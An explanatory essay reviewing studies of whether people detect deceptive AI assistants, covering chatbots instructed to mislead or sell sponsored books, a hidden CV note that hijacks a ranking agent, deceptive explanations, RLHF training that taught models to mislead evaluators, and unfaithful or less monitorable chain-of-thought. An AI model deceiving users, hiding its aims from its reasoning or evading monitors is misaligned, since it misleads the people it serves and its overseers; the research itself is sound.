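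The players were whoever stopped at the stand, and the researchers don't know how much experience these people had with chatbots. The game allows replays, so the 415 verdicts may come from fewer than 415 people.

### The signs that players missed

The deceptive agent did leave traces in its wording. Candussio and colleagues counted several features in 2,269 answers.

| Feature | Honest agent | Deceptive agent |
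|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Answers with at least one hedge, such as "perhaps" | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Question marks per answer | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Ellipses per answer | 0.004 | 0.024 |

The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that gives each feature a weight, to the differences between the two agents in each session. The formula identified the deceiver in 75.6 per cent of the sessions held back from the fitting. Questions the agent asked the player in return counted most, followed by hedges, ellipses and brevity.

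So the players missed something, although the 19-point gap between them and the formula exaggerates how much. The formula was trained on more than 300 games in which the researchers had marked the deceiver, while a player saw the answer only after giving a verdict. Picking the agent that used fewer words is a fairer comparison because it needs no training. This rule was right 60.8 per cent of the time, only about four points better than the players, and the researchers came up with it after the games were over.

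The instructions probably produced some of the signs. In all three cases, the deceptive agent had to divert the conversation if the player asked about the crucial moment or method, and answering with a question is an easy way to do that. The honest agent had to explain anything it left out, which takes extra words. A deceiver with different instructions might write differently. Answers within a session also resemble each other, so the 2,269 answers provide less evidence than 2,269 independent ones would, as Candussio and colleagues acknowledge. All of them came from one model answering in Italian about three made-up crimes.

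People may do better if they can study examples first. In *Seamless Deception* (Ashok, Armstrong and May, 2026), computer science students who had done so judged whether a model was hiding knowledge. They were right 64 or 70 per cent of the time, depending on how the researchers had made the model hide it. But there were only ten students, and they often disagreed with each other.

### A quiz with an unreliable partner

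The festival's players knew only what the case file and the agents told them about the crime, but users often know a little about their own questions, and a quiz can show how much that helps. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to ten two-option questions. Some took the quiz alone. Another 354 could chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others, at random. The researchers gave a mild warning that the partner could be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

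People followed Claude 88.6 per cent of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. Much of this gap reflects what they already knew rather than an ability to spot deception. People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2 per cent of the time, so someone who ignored Claude completely would still have agreed with it on about 70 per cent of the questions where it was right and 30 per cent of those where it was wrong. On questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer, the accuracy of people who saw its messages fell to 55.1 per cent, and they would have earned more by not reading them.

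Human persuaders, whom the researchers paid for success, lowered accuracy less, to 62.4 per cent. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, another language model, deceptive arguments lowered accuracy from 75.3 to 57.8 per cent. Claude's messages were about five times as long as the human persuaders' and used more words such as "completely" and "totally". Greater use of such words was associated with greater compliance, though other features of Claude's writing may explain the association.

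In one encouraging result, compliance with Claude's wrong arguments fell by about 1.6 points with each successive question, while compliance with its right ones hardly changed. Liu and colleagues also found that people who had stayed at least 80 per cent confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude less often afterwards, 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6. They seem to have noticed that Claude was wrong on a question they knew and become warier about the rest.

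Magnus calls this calibration. It worked here because Claude deceived people on randomly chosen questions, so a lie about one subject was fair evidence of how it behaved on the others. The drug seller's assistant would not choose at random which subjects to lie about.

### Buying a book from a persuasive chatbot

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 regular ebook readers chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. Most participants were not warned beforehand. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, and the rest talked to a chatbot powered by one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

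The chatbot's instructions varied by group. For one group, it placed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. For others, it was told to persuade people to choose the sponsored books, and for one of these groups it was also told to hide that it was doing so. Another group used the persuading chatbot but received a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.

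| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot that hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |

Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. Talking to a chatbot therefore made little difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to sell nearly tripled the rate. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models.

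After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or steering. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their detection score was the share of those books that were actually sponsored. Those who said no scored zero. With the persuading chatbot, only 22.3 per cent of participants reported any bias, but 80.1 per cent of the books they named were sponsored. Multiplying these two figures gives the detection score of 17.9 per cent.

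When the chatbot hid its intent, 14.6 per cent of participants reported bias, and 68.0 per cent of the books they named were sponsored. The 14.6 per cent may overstate how many people detected the hidden sales pitch, because some participants reported bias without one. Among users of the search page, 2.9 per cent reported bias and 24.4 per cent of the books they named were sponsored. For the neutral chatbot, the figures were 3.6 and 37.6 per cent. Dividing the first figure by the second in each group suggests that about one in ten people who named a sponsored book reported bias, although nobody was trying to persuade them. They weren't wholly mistaken, since the sponsored books were listed first. The hidden sales pitch can therefore have made only a few more people in every hundred suspicious.

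### How the chatbot sold its books

The chatbots mostly steered readers toward sponsored books without lying. Invented claims were only about three percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of the others. The chatbots praised sponsored books and linked them to the reader's tastes, while adding caveats to the other books or describing them flatly. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of those caveats and flat descriptions. Salvi and colleagues caution that the chatbots chose their tactics in response to each reader, so the correlation doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choices. These tactics do help explain why readers noticed so little, since someone who hasn't read a novel can't tell that a dull summary of it is unfair.

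The warning and the labels roughly doubled the detection score, to 35.1 per cent, but didn't significantly reduce sales. That score still seems very low for people who could read "Sponsored" on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suspect that readers saw the label as a fact about the book and didn't connect it with the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have thought that promotion isn't bias if the seller admits it, in which case their answer was reasonable even though it scored zero.

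Readers who were steered from one decent novel to another also lost very little, so they had little reason to be on guard. The researchers offered each reader a dollar in place of the chosen book, and between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups, a net loss of about one in seven of the people who had kept their book.

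### Hidden aims in advice and office work

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people invented dilemmas about money or personal relationships, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI agent. Some agents were neutral, some had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and some had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics.

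People moved towards a harmful option in about 60 per cent of the financial cases with either kind of manipulative agent, roughly twice as often as with the neutral agent. In the emotional cases, they did so about 42 per cent of the time, compared with 12.8 per cent with the neutral agent. Yet at least three quarters of each group called their agent helpful.

The researchers didn't ask whether the agent had ulterior motives, but some participants brought it up. In the financial cases, 13.2 per cent did so after talking to an agent with a hidden aim and 28.9 per cent after talking to one that also had the tactics. Nobody said it about the neutral agent, so unprompted suspicion was rare but informative. In the emotional cases, the figures were 8.1 and 9.7 per cent, against 2.5 per cent for the neutral agent, a difference that could be due to chance. The groups were small, so each percentage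 represents at most about a dozen people. Others may have been suspicious without mentioning it.

The list of tactics didn't make the agents any more effective at producing harmful choices, and in the financial cases it may have made them easier to notice. If so, people notice clumsy selling more often than they notice an agent subtly favoring the wrong option, even though that can do as much harm.

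In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of deception, in which an outsider takes control of a user's assistant. They asked 303 people to do office and everyday tasks with AI agents that could read files or handle email. In one task, a job applicant had hidden a note in his CV that made the agent rank him above better candidates. The user saw only a plausible recommendation.

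All participants received some form of general warning. Among those who saw only a single notice at the start, 8.6 per cent later reported anything unusual, counting those who answered "unsure". The rate was 20.0 per cent with a reminder beside every answer and 25.0 per cent with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent produced something suspicious. Only 2.7 per cent of participants correctly described an attack. The article gives inconsistent group sizes, so the comparison between warnings is less reliable than the low overall rates.

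Beforehand, 75.3 per cent of participants were confident they could spot problems with an AI system. Only about a quarter of those who received the single notice remembered seeing it. They were busy choosing a candidate or answering email, and one said he had been concentrating on solving the problem. Technical experts did no better than other people. Li and colleagues think expertise can make matters worse, because experts examine the quality of the work and trust the process behind it. That may be right, but the difference with the single notice was small, at 6.8 versus 9.6 per cent, or about five people versus eleven.

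### Warnings that worked

People resisted much better in an experiment reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026). The 488 participants asked an AI adviser about a subject they felt unsure about, like managing their money. The adviser had a hidden harmful aim, such as pushing them into risky investments. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how true they thought a related statement was, from 0 to 100.

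People who saw an ordinary chat window moved 15.3 points towards the adviser's aim. For the others, a notice after the third reply warned that the chatbot could be manipulative, and tags marked each reply that contained a manipulative tactic. They could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic and the aim it might serve. This group moved only 3.3 points.

People who received no warnings had some sense that the advice was biased. On average, they rated its bias 4.3 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint, but the advice still influenced them. People who received warnings rated it 5.55. Knowing the adviser's goal and which sentence was meant to advance it seems to have been more useful than a vague sense of being pushed.

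However, the program produced its warnings by inspecting the adviser's plan, in which the adviser had to choose a tactic and an aim before each reply. The researchers had first tried to identify tactics from the text of the conversation. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. A user who could see the conversation but not the plan would have had no reliable warnings.

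The experiment also had no honest adviser. If the program had put similar warnings on good advice, people might have resisted it just as firmly. This is a serious possibility because Bond and DePaulo found that groups of judges differ mainly in how suspicious they are. The result is good evidence that accurate warnings protect people, but it can't show whether people became better at telling good advisers from bad ones.

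Smith and colleagues read all 1,927 messages from the participants who saw the warnings. About 40 per cent showed no resistance, and 28 per cent disputed what the adviser had said. Fewer than 5 per cent challenged the adviser's motives, even though the screen was displaying them. People who challenged its motives more often were not reliably less likely to move in the direction it was pushing (a correlation of −0.08), while people who went along with the adviser more often tended to move further (0.28). These are only correlations, but like the festival results, they give no sign that confronting the machine helps.

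Recognising the tactics may not be enough either. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), the study from which Smith and colleagues adapted their adviser, analysed 1,035 conversations and found that the manipulative tactics in them didn't correlate with how much people's beliefs changed. So a user who spotted every instance of flattery in a conversation would still not know how much it had influenced him.

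The bookshop's labels barely reduced sales, but that doesn't contradict this experiment, because the labels gave shoppers much less reason to ignore the chatbot. Shoppers who saw "Sponsored" had to work out what that meant for the chatbot's argument, and a sponsored novel may be a perfectly good choice. Smith and colleagues' participants, by contrast, learned that the adviser had a harmful aim.

### Becoming suspicious and being right

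To catch a deception, a user has to suspect it and then identify it correctly. Fewer than a quarter of the bookshop's customers noticed that the chatbot was steering them, although those who did could usually name a sponsored book. The festival's players were suspicious from the start because the game called for it, but they had trouble identifying deception correctly.

These results do not show that customers were better than players at detecting deception. The customers who spoke up were self-selected, and the persuading chatbot was not subtle. It used superlatives and emotional language for nearly all its sponsored books and almost none of the others. When it was instructed to hide its intent, fewer customers became suspicious, and those who did were less accurate. The players faced a deceiver that was trying not to stand out, and they had no facts of their own to check its story against.

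A general warning may therefore make the man with the dizziness wonder whether the seller's assistant is misleading him, but like the players, he would have two possible explanations for a fluent answer and little in the text to separate them. He would also be more likely to distrust an honest assistant. The experiments hardly measure this effect. At the festival, one agent was always guilty and players had to accuse somebody, whereas most users talk to a single assistant that may well be honest. Sabour and colleagues did include a neutral agent, and almost nobody suspected it, but those participants had received no warning.

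None of these experiments measured how often warned people accuse an honest assistant when they don't have to accuse anyone. That rate matters when deception is rare. If 5 per cent of assistants' answers were deceptive, the usefulness of a warned user's suspicion would depend mostly on how often the user suspected the honest 95 per cent.

### Long use, high stakes and deception that nobody ordered

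All of these encounters were short. A festival player could ask eight questions, Smith and colleagues' participants sent ten messages at most, and the bookshop study took about 11 minutes. A person who uses the same assistant for a year has far more chances to notice deception, but also sees far more correct answers, which could make him trust the assistant when it misleads him. The short experiments hint that experience could help or hurt. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers became harder to deceive over ten questions, while Sabour and colleagues' participants seemed to become slightly easier to mislead about emotional problems over time, although that trend could be due to chance.

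The stakes were also low, partly because researchers can't ethically talk people into ruinous decisions. For this reason, Sabour and colleagues used invented dilemmas and excluded volunteers who seemed vulnerable. People might be more careful with their own savings or symptoms. But participants in Li and colleagues' experiment rated a task that involved writing a medical report as the most serious, yet only 7.3 per cent noticed anything wrong with it. They might have looked more closely if the report had been about them.

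Participants in the quiz and bookshop experiments were also not allowed to search the web, so those experiments measured what people can detect using only the conversation and what they already know. Users can normally look up a claim they doubt, which would make their suspicion more useful.

In every experiment, someone had told the AI to mislead or persuade people, or had planted an instruction that made it do so. This matters less for the drug seller's assistant, which resembles those AIs fairly closely because it follows a company's orders. But a model might also learn to mislead users during training because doing so led to better ratings. Without an instruction to divert awkward questions, it might not hedge or answer with questions as the festival's deceiver did. Such deception is also much harder to study. Researchers who instruct an AI to deceive know from the start which one is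 the deceiver. Without that instruction, they would have to establish which false answers served an aim and which were honest errors before they could score how well people told them apart.

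## What an explanation does to someone who cannot check it

Suppose the man with the dizziness asks his assistant why it ruled out the tablets as the cause. It replies that the drug widens blood vessels only in the first three days, so the drug can't explain dizziness that has lasted a week. (This pharmacology is invented.) An explanation can help someone who is able to check it, because it gives them more statements to test than a bare verdict does, and a single false one could be grounds to reject the verdict. The man can check only that he has been dizzy for a week, which he told the assistant himself. He can't judge the rest, but he may find the answer more convincing simply because it now comes with a reason.

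How much an explanation should raise a user's confidence depends on how easily the assistant could have found a reason for a false conclusion. A pharmacist might struggle to defend a false conclusion. Suppose she can think of a plausible reason for 90 per cent of true conclusions and 30 per cent of false ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. A language model can write a plausible reason for almost anything. If it succeeds with 95 per cent of true conclusions and 90 per cent of false ones, the ratio is about 1.06, and a user who can't check the reason should be barely more confident than before. Goldman's indirect argumentative justification requires a novice to hear a rival expert reply, but this user hears only the assistant.

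### Reasons for false verdicts

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, tested how an AI system's explanations affect people's beliefs. In their online experiment, 1,192 Americans made 23,840 ratings of true and false statements, about half news headlines and half trivia, on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labelled the statement true or false, and the participant could change the rating. About half of the labels were deliberately wrong.

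Some participants saw only the label. Others also saw a reason. To get these reasons, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a statement and had it complete a sentence such as "This is TRUE because". One false headline said that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza", and GPT-3 supported it by citing a national bus tour for a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology".

In the main results, from 589 people who rated headlines, a wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. So most of the harm came from the label alone, and adding a reason increased it by a little over 40 per cent.

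Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional. A duller reason seems at least as likely. Someone who gives a true headline a 4 can move up only one point when an honest system agrees with her, but she can move down three when a deceptive system disagrees. (The trivia half has its own problem. The example of a deceptive explanation in the preprint tells people that an aircraft's black box is orange, which is true.)

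The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), examines what made some explanations weaker. It defines an explanation as logically valid if the label would have to be right whenever the explanation is true. The bus tour explanation seems to fail this test, since an organisation can tour the country without announcing an Abort-a-Palooza. Participants believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation supporting them was invalid than when it was valid. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference.

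So people can apparently notice some bad arguments, even on subjects they know little about. But a valid argument can have false premises. The assistant's story about blood vessels is valid, because a drug that acted only in the first three days could hardly cause dizziness on the seventh. The man can't work out by logic alone whether the drug acts that way.

Personal traits gave little protection. People who did well on the cognitive reflection test, which measures how well someone resists a tempting wrong answer, were not reliably harder to deceive. Wrong labels without explanations had more effect on people who trusted AI, but trust didn't significantly change how much an explanation added to the effect. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suspect overconfidence, but participants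 rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a persuasive explanation may itself have made them feel well informed.

This experiment used GPT-3, which is now several generations out of date. Later models are no less persuasive. In the quiz run by Liu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet talked many people out of right answers. But that quiz compared Claude with human persuaders, not with verdicts given without reasons, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the reasons.

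### Lay people and doctors looking at skin

A later study from MIT, Columbia University and elsewhere does make that comparison, with a newer model. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. An image-recognition program gave its own classification of each photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that ten of these classifications were right and two were wrong.

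Everyone saw the program's verdict and its confidence level. One group saw nothing else, while the others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the verdict, a set of similar photographs, or a plain-English explanation from OpenAI's GPT-4V. Participants judged each photograph both with and without this help.

| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
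|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Language model's explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanation made people follow the AI more in both cases. Because the AI was right five times out of six, people who read explanations gained the most overall, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for people who saw only the verdict. The extra harm from wrong explanations is less certain than it looks in the table, because the confidence interval for that harm only just excludes zero.

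Deferring to this AI was reasonable, since someone who copied it every time would have scored 83 per cent, while participants with AI help averaged 75.8. But the same habit would be harmful with a less accurate source. Suppose the drug seller's assistant is right about its own drugs' side effects only 30 per cent of the time. If people responded to it as they did to the skin program, a bare verdict would lower their accuracy by about 8 points (0.3 × 8.6 − 0.7 × 14.6), and a verdict with a written explanation by about 11.

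An image program made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V wrote a justification for each one, right or wrong. It stretched real criteria to fit the verdict and rarely invented a symptom. For example, it supported a false alarm about a harmless mole by saying that one half didn't match the other. Three dermatologists scored the explanations, and lay people preferred the language model to the heat map and the similar photographs most clearly where those scores were low. The wrong verdicts here were honest errors, but a seller who wanted a plausible case for a false conclusion could get one in the same way.

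The doctors in the study seem to have resisted wrong advice from the AI much better. Xu and colleagues showed 153 primary care physicians photographs of 34 possible skin conditions and asked for up to three diagnoses of each. The wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, whatever form of explanation came with it.

That result is weaker than it looks. Without help, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, so their accuracy could not fall far. A doctor who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one has deferred to the AI, but her score stays the same.

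The researchers also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, which allows a better test of expertise. They called participants deferential if they answered correctly only when the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors (p = 0.037). By this measure, students relied on the AI more than doctors did, but the measure partly reflects skill, since someone who knows little dermatology will often be wrong where the AI is wrong, even without copying it. The students probably fall between doctors and lay people, but the lay people did an easier task, so the three groups' results aren't directly comparable.

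### Checking an opinion or forming one

Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that Xu explains the difference by how each group uses the AI. A clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her training, while a non-expert uses the same explanation to form an opinion. If the explanation mentions an "irregular border", the doctor can compare it with the hundreds of borders she has seen, but the lay person looks at the photograph again and starts to see an irregular border.

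The order of events supports this account. Even the doctors became more deferential when they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own judgment, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a report from the lead author's department on the version that Nature Medicine published in August 2026. In the preprint, the rise was largest among doctors who saw the language model's explanation first, whose deferential share was 19 points higher. A doctor who has not yet thought of a diagnosis has less to compare the explanation with, which briefly puts her in something like the lay person's position.

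Lay people who deferred completely to the AI had been right 65.8 per cent of the time without it, compared with 72.5 per cent for other lay people. It makes sense for people who know less to defer more, since they have the most to gain from an honest assistant, but it also makes them the easiest for a deceptive one to mislead.

### Training that rewards approval

Developers can make a model's explanations more misleading without meaning to. The people who rate a model's answers during training can reward only what looks right to them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect of this by comparing small language models before and after such training. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

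In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could search the passage, but at several thousand words it was too long to read properly in that time. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program written by a model worked, and they could run their own tests.

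| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple automatic tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators approved of the trained models' work more often in all three cases, although it was barely more correct. Their effort had not dropped, since on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

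Before training, a model with a wrong answer sometimes started by defending one option and ended up defending the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. In one case it made up quotations with precise figures for how much open-access publishing would add to the British economy, and an evaluator gave those figures as the reason for agreeing. The faulty programs also became harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote but failed most of the hidden tests.

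Whether this is deception depends on how we read "because" in the definition. Training strengthened whatever won approval, and a wrong answer wins approval only if the evaluator falsely believes it is right, so the false belief produces the reward. But the experiment doesn't show that the model represented the evaluator's belief as a goal, and the model may simply have learned a style. There is fairly good evidence that training on approval was the cause, since models that Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness misled people far less often.

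These models had about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), which is tiny by current standards, and companies have changed how they train models since 2024. The lasting lesson is that training on approval removed the contradictions and silly evidence that evaluators had relied on to spot wrong answers.

### What displayed reasoning leaves out

An assistant's displayed reasoning, which researchers call its chain of thought, might reveal more than an explanation written for the user. If the drug seller had ordered the assistant to protect sales, the reasoning might include that order. The user can rely on the reasoning only if it is faithful, meaning that it shows what actually influenced the answer.

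In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested the faithfulness of models' reasoning. They gave a model a multiple-choice question, then repeated the question with a hint at one of the options. If the model switched to that option, the hint had presumably influenced it, and the model should mention the hint in its reasoning. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

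Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download and run, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Models followed a hint in 10,276 cases and acknowledged it in their reasoning in 69.7 per cent of those cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent this time. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible changes in the model, and a looser standard for what counted as an acknowledgement. A second way of scoring the same responses raised the overall figure to 82.6 per cent, so no single percentage describes how faithful a model is.

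The type of hint also mattered. Models acknowledged 79.4 per cent of the hints that supposedly came from an answer key obtained without permission, but only 53.9 per cent of those that quoted a Stanford professor's opinion and 35.5 per cent of those that said the model itself had given the answer before. So if the man says he is sure his tablets are harmless and the assistant goes along with him, its reasoning may well not mention his opinion.

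Users who read only the final answer see even less. By a rough count of keywords, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5 per cent of the time but in their answers only 28.6 per cent of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, mentioned it in its reasoning 93 per cent of the time and never in its answers. Young calls this suppression. That may be too strong, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, but the user misses the information either way.

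Reasoning can be unfaithful even without artificial, planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models answered yes both to whether X was greater than Y and to whether Y was greater than X, and gave reasoning to support each answer. It also found cases in which the reasoning contained no false account of the decision but left out an important part of it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) concludes that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

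*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't solve the problem without writing out the steps. When the question is easy, a model may reach an answer early and go on writing steps that no longer affect it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) proposes testing such steps by replacing one with its opposite and checking whether the answer changes. Someone who controls the model can do this, but a user who can only read the steps can't. Denying a side effect that is in the leaflet doesn't require a long calculation, so the drug seller's assistant could do it without much written reasoning.

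The newest models may be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows "a substantial decrease" in how well others can monitor it this way. It can also do many more tasks without written reasoning. Google DeepMind calls its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, though it says the reasoning is still legible and informative. Davies and Bearman propose five measures that developers should publish, including how faithful the reasoning is and how much harmful behaviour a monitor misses. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published some of the five, but none has published them all.

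Displayed reasoning can still help a developer who reads a lot of it. OpenAI has said that monitoring its agents' reasoning would probably have caught their attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026 if the monitor had been running. An incriminating sentence is strong evidence even if most incriminating thoughts never appear in writing.

A single user will usually see reasoning that doesn't mention a hidden instruction, which is much weaker evidence than a mention. Suppose a hidden instruction shapes 5 per cent of an assistant's answers, and the reasoning mentions it in 70 per cent of those cases and never otherwise. When the reasoning doesn't mention an instruction, the chance that one shaped the answer falls from 5 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mention rate of 25 per cent, it falls only to 3.8 per cent. Nobody had told the models in these tests not to mention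 the hints, but a drug seller could certainly tell its assistant not to mention an instruction.

### When an explanation does help

This doesn't mean that bare verdicts are better in general. Danry and colleagues cite earlier studies in which honest explanations helped people judge whether information was true and reduced overreliance on AI. In the skin study, doctors' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely when they saw the language model's explanations, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without any AI. For doctors, these explanations kept their advantage over other kinds of explanation when the AI was wrong, but lay people's confidence became a worse guide to their accuracy in those cases.

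An explanation is most useful to a non-expert when its conclusion depends on a claim he can check. If the assistant had said that the tablets can't be the cause because the leaflet doesn't list dizziness, the man could have opened the box and found within a minute that it does, without knowing any pharmacology. He can't check the story about blood vessels this way. He could ask for a reason he can check, and an honest assistant could often give one. But a deceptive assistant could answer with a true detail that doesn't settle the question, such as the leaflet's statement that most people tolerate the drug well.

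Some researchers have a second AI argue the other side, to supply what a single explanation lacks. Danry and colleagues describe another approach, in which the AI turns its explanation into a question. In one of their earlier experiments, people were better at spotting logically flawed statements after such questions than after explanations from a system that was always right. This is presumably because a question makes people work out the reason themselves. Danry and colleagues warn that a deceptive system could also ask leading questions, and that people might find this harder to detect.

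## Whether a clinician's red flags work on an assistant

Suppose the man with the dizziness shows his conversation with the assistant to his doctor. She knows little about language models, but over twenty years she has seen patients who hid their drinking or wanted a sick note they didn't need. She has learned to distrust stories that change between visits, evasive answers, and reassurances she didn't ask for. She also notices when a patient is oddly precise, flatters her, doesn't want her to call his previous doctor, or is certain about something specialists still dispute.

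A clinician's red flags are unreliable even in patients, but if deception makes them more common, they give her a reason to look further. She can't assume that deception has this effect in an assistant.

| Sign | Why a deceiving person may show it | Why a deceptive assistant may show it | What else produces it in an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A story that changes | He forgets which version he told | It drops a claim once the user has caught it | Random variation, giving way to an objection, correcting an error |
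| Evasive answers | The truth would hurt him and a flat lie is risky | Its instructions tell it to divert certain questions | Real uncertainty, rules about sensitive subjects, a vague question |
| Unprompted reassurance | He is thinking about the accusation he fears | Its owner wants worried customers to stay calm | Trained politeness |
| Unusual precision | Details make an invented story sound real | Figures make a false claim persuasive | Invented facts with no aim behind them, or exact figures from a good source |
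| Flattery | He wants goodwill before he asks for something | Users who feel understood are easier to sell to | Training on users' ratings |
| Discouraging a second opinion | Somebody else might expose him | A check could cost its owner a sale | A fair warning about a bad source |
| Certainty where the field is uncertain | Doubt would invite questions | Confidence persuades | Ignorance of the dispute, or a request for a short answer |

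### What the evidence says about each sign

A changing story is probably the sign most likely to mislead her. A human liar has to remember what he said, but a language model normally receives the earlier conversation, including its own claims, again before each answer. When its story changes, the cause is often something other than a forgotten lie. *Honest Non-Signals* (2026), a post on Punya Mishra's blog, describes a test based on the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. The picture was doctored so that one circle really was bigger. Claude said so, but when the tester asked whether this wasn't the Ebbinghaus illusion, it apologised and said the circles were equal.

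A patient who took back a true statement that quickly would seem to be hiding something. The post argues that Claude produced the apology that tends to follow a challenge, so its "confession" revealed little about how it had reached the first answer. If the assistant changes its story, the doctor has better evidence of sycophancy than of deceit.

Evasiveness has more support as a red flag. At the science festival, the deceptive agent answered with a question three times as often as the honest one, although much of that was probably because it had been instructed to divert awkward questions. But the honest agent sometimes had things to hide too. In the case of the stolen bank passwords, a malfunction had shut it down for about an hour around the time of the theft. It was instructed that this was embarrassing and that it should mention the shutdown only if the detective asked about that period.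 Real assistants also have innocent reasons to hold back, since a company may forbid its assistant to discuss competitors or give legal advice.

A deceptive answer can be precise. In an example from *Confidently Deceptive*, researchers instructed an OpenAI model to answer falsely and asked it for a blog post arguing that birds aren't real. It wrote that bird sightings had dropped by nearly forty per cent within weeks of September 11, and rated its own answer as almost certainly incorrect. But the court opinions that ChatGPT invented for two lawyers in 2023 were just as precise, and nobody has shown that it had any aim in inventing them. Precise detail is therefore a poor sign of deceit, but it does give the doctor something definite to look up.

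Flattery is hard to separate from good manners. In the festival's supervillain case, the deceptive agent was told to sound calm, friendly and cooperative, and the honest agent was told to sound calm and kind. In the bookshop experiment, a more specific kind of flattery, telling a reader that a book suits someone with her tastes, did distinguish sponsored books from others. But an honest bookseller who remembers what a customer likes would say the same.

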